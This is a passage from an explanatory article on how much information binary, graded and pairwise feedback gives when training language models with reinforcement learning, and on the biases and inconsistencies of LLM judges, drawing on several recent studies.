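The size of that gain depends on how the test is set up. In another table in the paper, the untrained model's baseline on GSM8K, taken from earlier work, is 88.2%, which leaves little to gain. The harder tests are better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 40.3%. Training 13 parameters raised this to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%, close to the 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

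Finding those 13 numbers, which hold 208 bits, took 90,000 rewards, because the GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each. A successful change that takes few bits to describe may still be hard to find. The shape of the adapter also matters. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compared more than 12 adapter methods and found that rank-1 adapters severely limited gains in reasoning, contrary to the Thinking Machines result. An adapter may therefore have enough bits to store a successful change and still not learn it in training.

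An advantage of a small update is that it has little room to memorise the training questions. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used this to guarantee a limit on how far a model's accuracy on new questions of the same kind can fall below its accuracy on the questions it was tested on. The limit is tighter when the update takes fewer bits to write down and the model is tested on more questions. For a four-billion-parameter model, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above that of the untrained model in four domains. They produced these compact updates by training a larger adapter on rewards, then training a tiny one to copy it token by token. Training the tiny adapter directly on rewards gave weaker guarantees.

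All these experiments rewarded verified answers or passing tests, without an LLM judge. They show what a model can learn from correct binary labels, but an LLM judge's labels are often wrong.

### Too few bits, or well-aimed ones?

From the same arithmetic, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He estimates that in pretraining a model can learn up to 16 bits from each token early on and about 3 bits for most of the process. Reinforcement learning on a long reasoning task may give one bit after 10,000 tokens, or 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower.

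LLM judges often compare shorter answers, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. One label for two answers of 500 tokens each gives 0.001 bits per token, 3,000 times less than Ord's figure for pretraining.

Rewards provide little information when the student is nearly always wrong, which is when it has the most to learn. Suppose the right answer is a single word, and the student gives it a probability of one in 100,000. Showing the student the answer provides 16.6 bits. Marking the student's own guess as right or wrong provides 0.0002 bits on average. At a probability of one half, both methods provide one bit.

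Yet reinforcement learning on language models works, and often quickly. The usual explanation is that the few bits in a reward all concern success, while most of the information in a page of text concerns its exact wording, which has little to do with solving a problem. Morris and colleagues explain that when a model makes many attempts, features that lead to success turn up more often in rewarded answers, so their effects accumulate over many updates, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. A worked solution doesn't show which of its parts matter, so a model trained on it has to learn the irrelevant details as well.

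TinyLoRA's advantage over training on worked solutions fits this explanation, but it isn't a clean test because the worked solutions were not the student's own. The researchers note that training the student on its own outputs might have gone differently. Ord accepts that some bits are worth far more than others, and that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He suspects that the shortage of bits will mainly affect how broadly a model improves, so that it can become extremely good at the tasks developers reward while gaining little elsewhere, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had singled out.

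Both sides can be right, because the number of bits a student needs depends on what it can already do. A student that already has most of an ability needs only enough information to select it, which is less than it would need to learn the ability from scratch.

### Drawing out an ability

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They defined a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program can use a particular model, which does not count toward its length. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so they looked for the shortest programs they could find. Some contained compressed examples, and others contained a prompt or a small adapter.

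A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph of plain text, was enough to bring the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A smaller Olmo3 model reached 67.6% when it started from pretrained parameters, but nothing the researchers tried got it above 1.1% when it started from random ones. Almost all the information needed for the task was therefore already in the pretrained model.

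The result shows that a small change can be enough to make a capable model perform much better. But 4,358 wins and losses wouldn't necessarily have the same effect, because the researchers searched through training data to find their programs and counted only the length of the finished programs. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap it measured.

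*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why very little data can be enough. A student might have learned 1,024 equally likely rules for a task without knowing which one applies. A label that only one rule predicted would identify that rule immediately, reducing the student's uncertainty by 10 bits. The one-bit limit still holds because it applies to the average. Such a label would appear only once in 1,024 times, so the question that produced it would provide about 0.01 bits on average. The best question would divide the rules in half, and ten such questions would always identify the right rule.

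A thousand comparisons between a good answer and an obviously broken one provide almost no information, because the student model could have predicted the labels. Comparisons between two plausible ways of answering are more useful for a developer to label, provided the judge gets them right.

### Teaching a new one

If a student never succeeds, a pass-or-fail reward is always 0, so it holds no information. Thinking Machines point out that such a student learns nothing, however long it trains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes how the problems that most require new kinds of reasoning therefore give no signal. It proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, as a solution.

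The obstacle is finding a correct answer, which can take far more attempts than the answer has bits. A ten-digit telephone number holds about 33 bits. Someone could find it with 34 yes-or-no questions by asking each time whether it lies in the upper half of the remaining range. A student that has to guess all ten digits at once, and learns only whether the guess was right, would need billions of attempts, whereas one sentence stating the number would teach it directly.

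Unlike pass-or-fail rewards, preference labels can give the student a signal before its first success, because a judge comparing two wrong answers can still prefer the one that got further. This works only if the judge can tell which wrong answer is closer to correct, and that may be difficult on the problems the student can't yet solve.

Researchers disagree about whether binary rewards have taught language models anything new. Much of the debate concerns pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) summarises the sceptical evidence. Trained models do better on the first attempt, but untrained ones catch up when $k$ is large. This suggests that training mostly makes the student more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while making those solutions somewhat less varied. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*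 (2026) defends the opposite view with theory and experiments. It argues that rewards improve simple steps the student can already perform some of the time, and that the student can then chain these steps into solutions it could not find before.

These positions differ less than they seem to. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the student gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 60% of the time, which a user would call a new ability. But the untrained student, given 10,000 attempts, would almost certainly have solved the problem at least once, so a researcher who measures pass@10,000 would see almost no gain. With twenty such steps, the untrained student would succeed about once in a million attempts, and few researchers would sample enough answers to find the ability.

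A model can learn from wins and losses even from a very low starting point, if the results are correct and plentiful. Ord cites DeepMind's systems for Go and Atari games, which used reinforcement learning to reach strongly superhuman play. These systems were scored by the rules of the game and could play an enormous number of games, but each mastered only a narrow task. A student that learns from an LLM judge lacks a perfect scorer and usually has a broader task to learn. Binary labels are therefore most promising for teaching new abilities when the student sometimes makes partial progress and the judge can reliably recognise it.

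### Why a limit on bits does not limit behaviour

It would be a mistake to conclude that a training run with few bits can only make small changes. In GRPO and similar methods, the update from one answer has roughly this form:

$$G = \hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second factor is the gradient, the change in the parameters that would most rapidly make answer $y$ more likely. It contains one number for every parameter and depends only on the student and its answer. The judge affects only the advantage, $\hat{A}$, which is a single number. Thinking Machines show that the update therefore cannot hold more information about what the judge rewards than the entropy of $\hat{A}$.

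That result limits how precisely the labels can determine which of the possible changes is made. The size of the change also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and what the student has already learned. Each of TinyLoRA's 13 numbers can alter weights throughout the model.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that a robot needed only 900 bits of human feedback to learn a backflip. That is far too little information to specify every joint movement. The labels supplied information about the goal, and the robot worked out the movements by practising in a simulator.

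A language model can change just as much in response to a simple preference. Suppose a student writes half its answers as bulleted lists and half as prose, and the judge consistently prefers lists. Choosing between the two styles takes one bit. If training makes the student always use lists, its behaviour moves by a KL divergence of 1 bit per answer, or a million bits over a million answers. The change would be just as large if the judge were wrong to prefer lists.

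## What a win-or-lose label leaves out, and what graded feedback adds

A binary preference label gives a tidier layout the same credit as the removal of a dangerous mistake. Economists call this kind of feedback ordinal, because it only puts the options in order. Cardinal feedback also measures how far apart they are, such as 5 units for one pair of answers and 0.2 for another. A score out of ten is cardinal only if a two-point rise is worth the same from 3 to 5 as from 7 to 9, and the same on a medical question as on a request for a poem.

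### Why wins alone cannot settle a trade-off

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no training method is guaranteed to find the best model from ordinal labels alone. Suppose a developer must choose between models A and B, whose answers differ on three prompts. When asked about a drug dose, model A gives the safe amount and model B gives a dangerous one. On the other two prompts, model B writes slightly better. The table shows how much each better answer is worth if patients act on the advice directly, and if a pharmacist checks every dose so that the error does little harm.

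| Prompt | Label | Value if patients act on it | Value if a pharmacist checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | A wins | 100 | 0.1 |
| Letter | B wins | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summary | B wins | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Overall | B wins 2 to 1 | A is better by 99.6 | B is better by 0.3 |

Both situations produce the same labels, but a different model is better in each. A training method that uses only the labels must choose the same model both times, so it will choose the worse model in one of the situations. The same proof works for two prompts, using two sets of preferences that agree on the better answer to each prompt but give the prompts different weights.

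In symbols, the labelled data are

$$D = \big\{(x_i,\; y_i,\; y_i',\; \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \succsim_{x_i} y_i'\,])\big\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Each entry holds a prompt $x_i$, two answers, and a 1 if the first answer is at least as good as the second or a 0 if it is not. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that training could produce, and let $\succsim$ be the developer's preference between whole models. The theorem is that no method $f$ can guarantee

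$$f(D, \mathcal{F}) \succsim \pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \mathcal{F}$$

for every possible $\mathcal{F}$ and every possible $\succsim$. Collecting more labels does not help, and neither does a better judge, because the proof already assumes that every label is correct. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) studies the same idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and no noise, to separate the limits of comparisons from the effects of having too few or getting them wrong.

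The theorem shows that win-or-lose labels can't guarantee success, but they can still work in some cases. If one available model gives the best answer to every prompt, the labels are enough to identify it. They can fail when improving some answers makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for this trade-off in a DPO run by tracking 100 held-out examples. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Some of those increases may come from wrong labels or poor generalisation, so the share caused by unavoidable trade-offs may be lower than 27%.

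The theorem also depends on each label comparing two answers to the same prompt. A single bit recording which whole model the developer preferred would settle the example above. But people would have to try both models on a great many prompts first, which might take weeks.

### Why Bradley-Terry scores do not fill the gap

The Bradley-Terry model infers the gap between two answers' scores from how often one beats the other, but most preference datasets contain only one label for each pair. A single win is compatible with a true win rate of 51% or 99.9%. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but it still estimates a win rate rather than how much better one answer is.

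A win rate, even an exact one, reflects how easy it is to see the difference between two answers, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one pair of answers differs only by an obvious spelling mistake, and a second pair consists of sound medical advice and dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would choose the better answer in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry would give the two improvements about the same score.

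The same objection applies to the probabilities behind an LLM judge's verdict. They give the developer something like a win rate from a single call, which solves the problem of having only one label per pair. But a judge can be 99% sure which response is better when the only difference is a spelling mistake, so a high probability doesn't show that the difference in quality is large.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

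To collect cardinal labels, Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from experimental economics. Five labellers read more than 25,000 pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The pairs came from Anthropic's published assistant dialogues and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. The labellers said that naming an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better answer. Nobody paid, so the amounts are only as reliable as the labellers' guesses about what they would spend.

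In one pair, the answers were to a question about common data structures. The better answer listed several, while the other was a spreadsheet error code, and the labeller valued the improvement at 6.34. In another pair, both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative, and the labeller valued that improvement at 0.13. A binary label would have counted each as one win, although the labeller valued the first improvement about 49 times as highly.

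To train on these amounts, the researchers changed the DPO loss to

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - w\right)^2$$

where $w$ is the stated value of moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Ordinary DPO always gains something by pushing the two answers further apart. The new version, cardinal DPO, has a target for each pair. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the difference between the log-ratios should reach 63.4 for the data structures and only 1.3 for the nuclear family. The student therefore changes most where the labellers saw the most at stake.

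The cardinal version predicted the stated amounts on held-out pairs with a mean squared error 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. Some advantage was to be expected, because only the cardinal version was trained to reduce this error. But the result shows that the amounts were not just noise, since a model could not learn to predict noise on new pairs.

Three experiments tested whether the resulting models were better. The most direct imitated the example of models A and B. Two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each prompt and then say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, cardinal DPO favoured the model they preferred 90% of the time and ordinary DPO 83% of the time. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, where cardinal DPO made an acceptable choice in 92% and ordinary DPO in 33%. Win-or-lose labels were therefore usually enough in this test, but they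 worked badly when the size of the improvements mattered.

In a simulation, a reward model stood in for human preferences. One student model was trained only on which of two answers scored higher, and another on the exact difference between their scores. The second student gained 50% more reward, and was further ahead after 2,000 steps than the first was after 14,000. This is a best case, because the labels had no errors and came from the same reward model that measured the result.

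The third experiment used the real labels and an ordinary training setup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rated how important each held-out pair was and judged whether its two answers differed in substance or style.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
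| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

With cardinal labels, more of the student's successes were on substance and fewer on style, as the theory predicts, but it was not right more often overall. The effect was small, and neither student did much better than chance on the unweighted measure. On Arena-Hard, 5.9% is 55% more wins than 3.8%, but only 2.1 percentage points higher. In the third row, Claude's ratings favoured the same student as the labellers' amounts did, which suggests that an LLM judge could itself supply some of the information in those amounts.

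### When comparisons are almost as good as rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove a more optimistic theorem in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* Under certain conditions, a learner that receives only the results of comparisons, never a numerical reward, can learn to do a task almost as well as possible with no more attempts than a learner that receives rewards directly. The number of comparisons someone must make for it depends on how complicated the reward is to learn, not on how many attempts the learner makes.

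The method turns comparisons back into rewards. It keeps all the reward functions that fit the comparisons made so far. When the learner needs a reward for a new attempt, the method checks whether those functions give it roughly the same value. If they do, it uses that value without requesting new comparisons. Otherwise, it requests many comparisons between the new attempt and one fixed reference attempt, converts the win rate into a score, and drops the functions that no longer fit.

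Converting win-or-lose labels into rewards requires a known formula, such as Bradley-Terry, that links the gap between two rewards to the chance of winning. That chance must also rise at some minimum rate as the gap grows. Wang and colleagues prove that without these conditions the best behaviour can be impossible to identify, for example when a judge always picks the better option, however small the difference.

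Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes that kind of judge, so the two results are compatible. In this setting, if a judge often picks the wrong answer when two answers are close in value and rarely does so when they are far apart, its error rate can be used to estimate the gap between them. A perfect judge makes no errors, so its labels don't provide this information.

Learning from errors takes more verdicts when errors are rare. Under Bradley-Terry, estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 independent verdicts on the same pair. A gap of 5 takes about 15,000, and a gap of 10 takes about 2.2 million. The largest gaps, which include the dangerous medical answers, are therefore the hardest to measure this way.

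LLM judges fit these conditions poorly. If a judge makes the same mistake each time it sees a pair, asking it again provides no new evidence. Judges that reason before answering tend to give probabilities near 0 or 1, which leaves few errors to learn from. The formula also assumes that errors become rarer as the stakes rise, but a judge can give the same near-certain verdict when an answer contains an obvious spelling mistake as when it recommends a fatal dose. The optimistic theorem shows that binary labels can contain cardinal information, but a developer cannot assume that a particular judge's labels do.

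### What happens when the judge gives grades

A developer can also ask the judge for a grade directly. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether student models learn more from grades than from true-or-false verdicts. Their judges checked one answer at a time against a rubric, usually one criterion per call, and gave either a true-or-false verdict or a grade from 0 to 10 for each criterion. The weighted total was the answer's reward in GRPO, which sampled eight answers to each prompt.

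The main experiments used two students with fewer than two billion parameters each, and two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. The students trained on medical or scientific questions. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded their answers against rubrics on two test sets in each subject, which gave eight comparisons per judge. The researchers also varied when the judge wrote its critique and how many criteria it checked at once.

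| Change in how the judge worked | Students improved: Qwen2.5-3B as judge | Students improved: GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Grades from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Critique after the verdict instead of before it | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8, with 2 ties |
| All criteria in one call instead of one per call | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Grades did better than win-or-lose labels in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence on its own, since a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses 23% of the time. The difference between judges is more informative. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, grades raised test scores by an average of 1.1 points out of 100, compared with about a third of a point with the smaller judge. Grades also did better in three of four comparisons with a seven-billion-parameter student. Judges apparently need some ability before the extra steps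 on the scale add useful information.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of grades mainly to fewer ties. With true-or-false verdicts, between 26% and 38% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt got identical rewards, depending on the student, judge and subject. In 3% to 8% of groups, all eight answers got the same reward, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal. Grades reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of fully tied groups in seven.

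This benefit differs from the one Whitfill and Slocum found. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so it treats a group whose rewards differ by 100 much like one whose rewards differ by 0.2. Grades can help it rank the answers to one prompt, but it discards most of the information they carry about how much one prompt matters relative to another. A developer who wants the student to concentrate on dangerous mistakes would have to change the algorithm as well as the label.

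### Critiques, and why accurate judges may teach less

Ties cannot be the whole explanation. When the smaller judge gave its verdict before its critique, ties became more common in all four settings. In medicine, for example, the share of tied pairs rose from 36% to 44% with one student. Yet the verdicts given first produced better students in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the critique comes first, a weak judge may write a mistaken one and then give a verdict to match.

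Verdicts followed by a critique gave the best or joint best result in 12 of 16 cases, and verdicts alone in only three. The text of the critiques cannot explain this difference, because a model writes from left to right, so a later critique cannot change an earlier verdict, and the student never saw the critiques. The difference must come from the instruction to write a critique, which may lead the judge to answer more carefully, or from chance variation between runs.

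Most surprisingly, the more accurate type of feedback often did not train better students. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, grades were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings but trained better students in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller judge, grades were more accurate in three of four settings but trained better students in only three of eight comparisons.

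The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because a grade that is one point off counts as 90% right, while a true-or-false verdict gets no partial credit. The gold standard also changed with the format, from a majority vote to an average grade. Even so, the mismatch resembles Raychev and colleagues' finding for short stories, where the more accurate judges usually trained worse writers. GRPO depends on the judge ranking a student's own answers correctly. A judge can do that even if it grades them all too generously, and a judge that makes few outright errors may still fail to distinguish between them.

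Checking all the criteria in one call takes less compute, but it made verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge also passed more criteria, especially in the early and middle parts of the rubric. In science, the share of tied pairs rose from 33% to 57% with one student and from 26% to 64% with the other.

In all these training runs, the student never saw the judge's written reasons, and a reward of 0.6 does not show which part of an answer to change. Zhang and colleagues tried passing on the judge's advice without training the student. The judge picked up to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight and wrote feedback, and the student revised its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Unlike the student, the judge had consulted the rubric when choosing what to improve, so part of the gain probably reflects knowledge of the marking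 scheme.

### Why comparing can be more reliable than scoring

All of this favours asking the judge for more than a binary label. The case for simple comparisons is that people, and often models, are better at them. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can assign a value to either. Someone comparing two essays doesn't have to remember what a score of 7 meant last week. Experts may also recognise qualities they could not have listed in advance, such as the persuasive force of a legal brief.

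Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each task, following instructions to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis. On a given task, a lawyer either scored the three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

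The researchers then measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. When they pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task, the correlation averaged 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. Choices were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

Individual judgments were much less reliable. A single choice matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores matched it 54.2%. Pooling explains the difference between these figures and the correlations. Each pair of quality levels on a task received about 17 choices, and if each choice had an independent 67% chance of being right, the majority would be right 93% of the time. Pooling cannot correct a rubric that leaves out what makes the better answers better, because everyone who uses it misses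 the same thing. Both answers got the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria.

All eight LLM judges in the study also did better at choosing than at scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89.0% of choices and 46.5% of rubric comparisons. Part of GPT-5.4's problem with scoring was how the rubric combined points. As the intended quality rose, GPT-5.4 awarded more points for merits (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 on average) but also deducted more for faults (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The totals were therefore 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers came last. The order improved considerably when the researchers ignored the deductions.

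Length accounts for much of the advantage of choices. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a judge could have scored almost perfectly by always picking the longer answer. To test this, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% of the time afterwards.

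If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the midpoint of those figures, 57.0%, estimates the preference for excellent answers with length balanced out. That is a little above the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the rubric figure isn't corrected for length. Length can also be part of an answer's quality, since a longer legal analysis may cover more of the exceptions a client needs to know about.

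Comparing answers can mislead LLM judges in other ways. For *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer from a pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. Four open models switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. The researchers also tested pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. Judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them. Comparison draws a judge's attention to whatever differs between two answers, which helps it notice differences in quality but also makes it easier to sway with tone.

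### How the two findings fit together

*JudgmentBench* and Zhang and colleagues tested different choices, though the first seems to favour the single bit and the second the finer grade. Both of Zhang's formats apply a rubric to one answer at a time, and they differ in how finely each criterion is marked. In *JudgmentBench*, rubric scores with many possible values did worse than a simple choice between two answers. Adding steps to a scale helps only if the rubric includes the qualities that matter.

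The studies also measured success in ways that favored the methods that won. Zhang's student models were trained on rubric verdicts and then tested with rubrics, so the tests would have revealed little about qualities that both sets of rubrics missed. The lawyers' choices benefited because the intended ranking almost always matched the ranking by length. Medical and scientific questions may also suit rubrics better than legal strategy does, because more of a good answer consists of facts that someone can list beforehand.

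The two findings suggest ways to address each other's weaknesses. If three-quarters of the comparisons on legal criteria end in ties, finer grades might separate some of those answers, as they did for Zhang's students. A judge can also compare two answers and report the size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers did this by putting a price on the better answer, and NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Nano does it by rating each comparison from 1 to 6. Yang and colleagues propose using the rubric to guide the comparison but not to produce the score.

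It is still uncertain which kind of label trains the best student. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which students trained with rubrics followed instructions better than students trained with preference-based reward models. But *JudgmentBench* trained no students, and Zhang and colleagues trained none on pairwise choices. A direct test would train separate students on choices, graded choices and rubric scores for the same answers, then have experts who had not seen the rubrics compare the results.

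## How judges err: inconsistency, bias and misleading agreement scores

Binary labels and grades out of ten can both be wrong. The damage depends partly on how many are wrong and partly on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### Random errors fade and consistent ones do not

Take two answers, A and B, where a careful judge would prefer B with probability $p$. A second judge has the same preferences, but a share $e$ of its labels flip at random. B can now win in two ways: the careful verdict favoured B and did not flip, or it favoured A and did. The new probability that B wins is

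$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.2, B wins 74% of the time instead of 90%. B stays ahead at any error rate below one half. At 74%, the majority of 25 independent labels would favour B more than 99% of the time, but the developer needs about six times as many labels as without errors to be equally confident of the order. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.0, so a reward model would still learn the right order but score the two closer together.

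Unlike random error, a consistent bias can reverse a judge's preference, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it. Suppose a careful judge prefers answer B to answer A 60% of the time, and A uses bullet points. A second judge picks the bulleted answer in 30% of cases regardless of content, and otherwise judges as carefully as the first. It therefore picks B only 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). A majority of 25 of its labels would favour A, the worse answer, about four times in five, and a majority of 1,000 almost always would.

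In the social sciences, random error makes a measurement unreliable and systematic error makes it invalid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to LLM judges and finds that research has concentrated on reliability, for example by checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts. That check would not detect a systematic error, such as always preferring bullet points.

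### Order, format and length

To measure each bias separately, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs of answers that deserved a tie, so that any preference between them would be a bias. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer the suspected bias would favor, minus the share for the other answer. A judge with no preference scores 0, and one that always picks the favored answer scores 1. The five judges tested date from 2024 and 2025.

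| Judge | Leaning towards formatted text | Leaning towards padded text | Chose a complete answer over a cut-off one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Format had the largest effect. The two answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. People may also find markdown easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Two people are too few to settle the matter. Some of the models' preference may also be a reasonable view about readability, since it was strongest on technical and factual questions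 and weakest in creative writing, where headings help least.

For the length test, a model padded answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. Three judges favoured the padded answers, but Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the shorter answer was worse because it had lost more than half its text, all five judges usually recognised that the longer one was better. Length bias therefore varies between judges, so a developer needs to test the particular judge.

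When Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, none favoured either position by more than 0.04. Order can still matter, because a judge that favours neither position on average can change many individual verdicts when the answers are swapped.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a test called SAGE to measure how often judges change their verdict when two answers are shown in the opposite order. The test has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, which is closer to what a judge sees during training. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3% and 43.6%. The figures for graduate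 students were 14.5% and 33.2%, but a different person judged each order, so these include ordinary disagreement between people.

Position bias is the easiest of these to neutralise. Shuffling the answers at random turns a judge's preference for the first one into random error, because the preference then helps good and bad answers equally. Shuffling can't do this for biases towards a format or length, because those are properties of the answers themselves.

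### What the corrections achieve

Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight corrections and reports four of them in most detail. With order swapping, the judge sees the two answers in both orders, and the pair counts as a tie if the verdicts disagree. With the rubric, the judge gives scores on five criteria. With the third correction, it reasons step by step before giving a verdict. The fourth combines the other three. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, the chatbot test that Zheng and colleagues introduced.

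| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swapping | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

The combined method clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash, and it probably helped Llama. It made little difference to the other two, although the test was too small to detect gains below about four or five points.

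Some of the benefit of order swapping comes from how the test treats ties. Ties made up 24% of the human verdicts, but four of the five judges declared a tie in only 3% to 4% of pairs under the plain prompt. Swapping creates more ties, and some of them match the human ones. On LLMBar, every pair has a better answer, so each new tie is a mistake, and swapping lowered the accuracy of all five judges. Gemini Pro fell from 83.5% to 76.0% and GPT-4o from 73.4% to 62.3%. A developer collecting training labels can avoid these mistakes by discarding the ties, which leaves fewer labels but removes the verdicts that depended on order.

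Better agreement with people did not always mean less bias. The combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but its bias towards markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers changed to a slight preference for padded ones. Reasoning first did more to reduce the markdown bias, which fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. No correction reduced length bias in every judge. Soumik recommends converting answers to the same format before judging them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but neither was tested in the comparison.

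### Verdicts that contradict each other

A judge's errors can show up even when nobody knows the right answer, because its verdicts can contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for two kinds of contradiction. In the first, the judge's separate scores for two answers don't match its direct comparison of them. This happened in 28.0% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 23.3% with Llama 3.1 70B. These figures include pairs that received equal scores but had a clear winner in the direct comparison, so the coarse five-point scale explains part of the mismatch.

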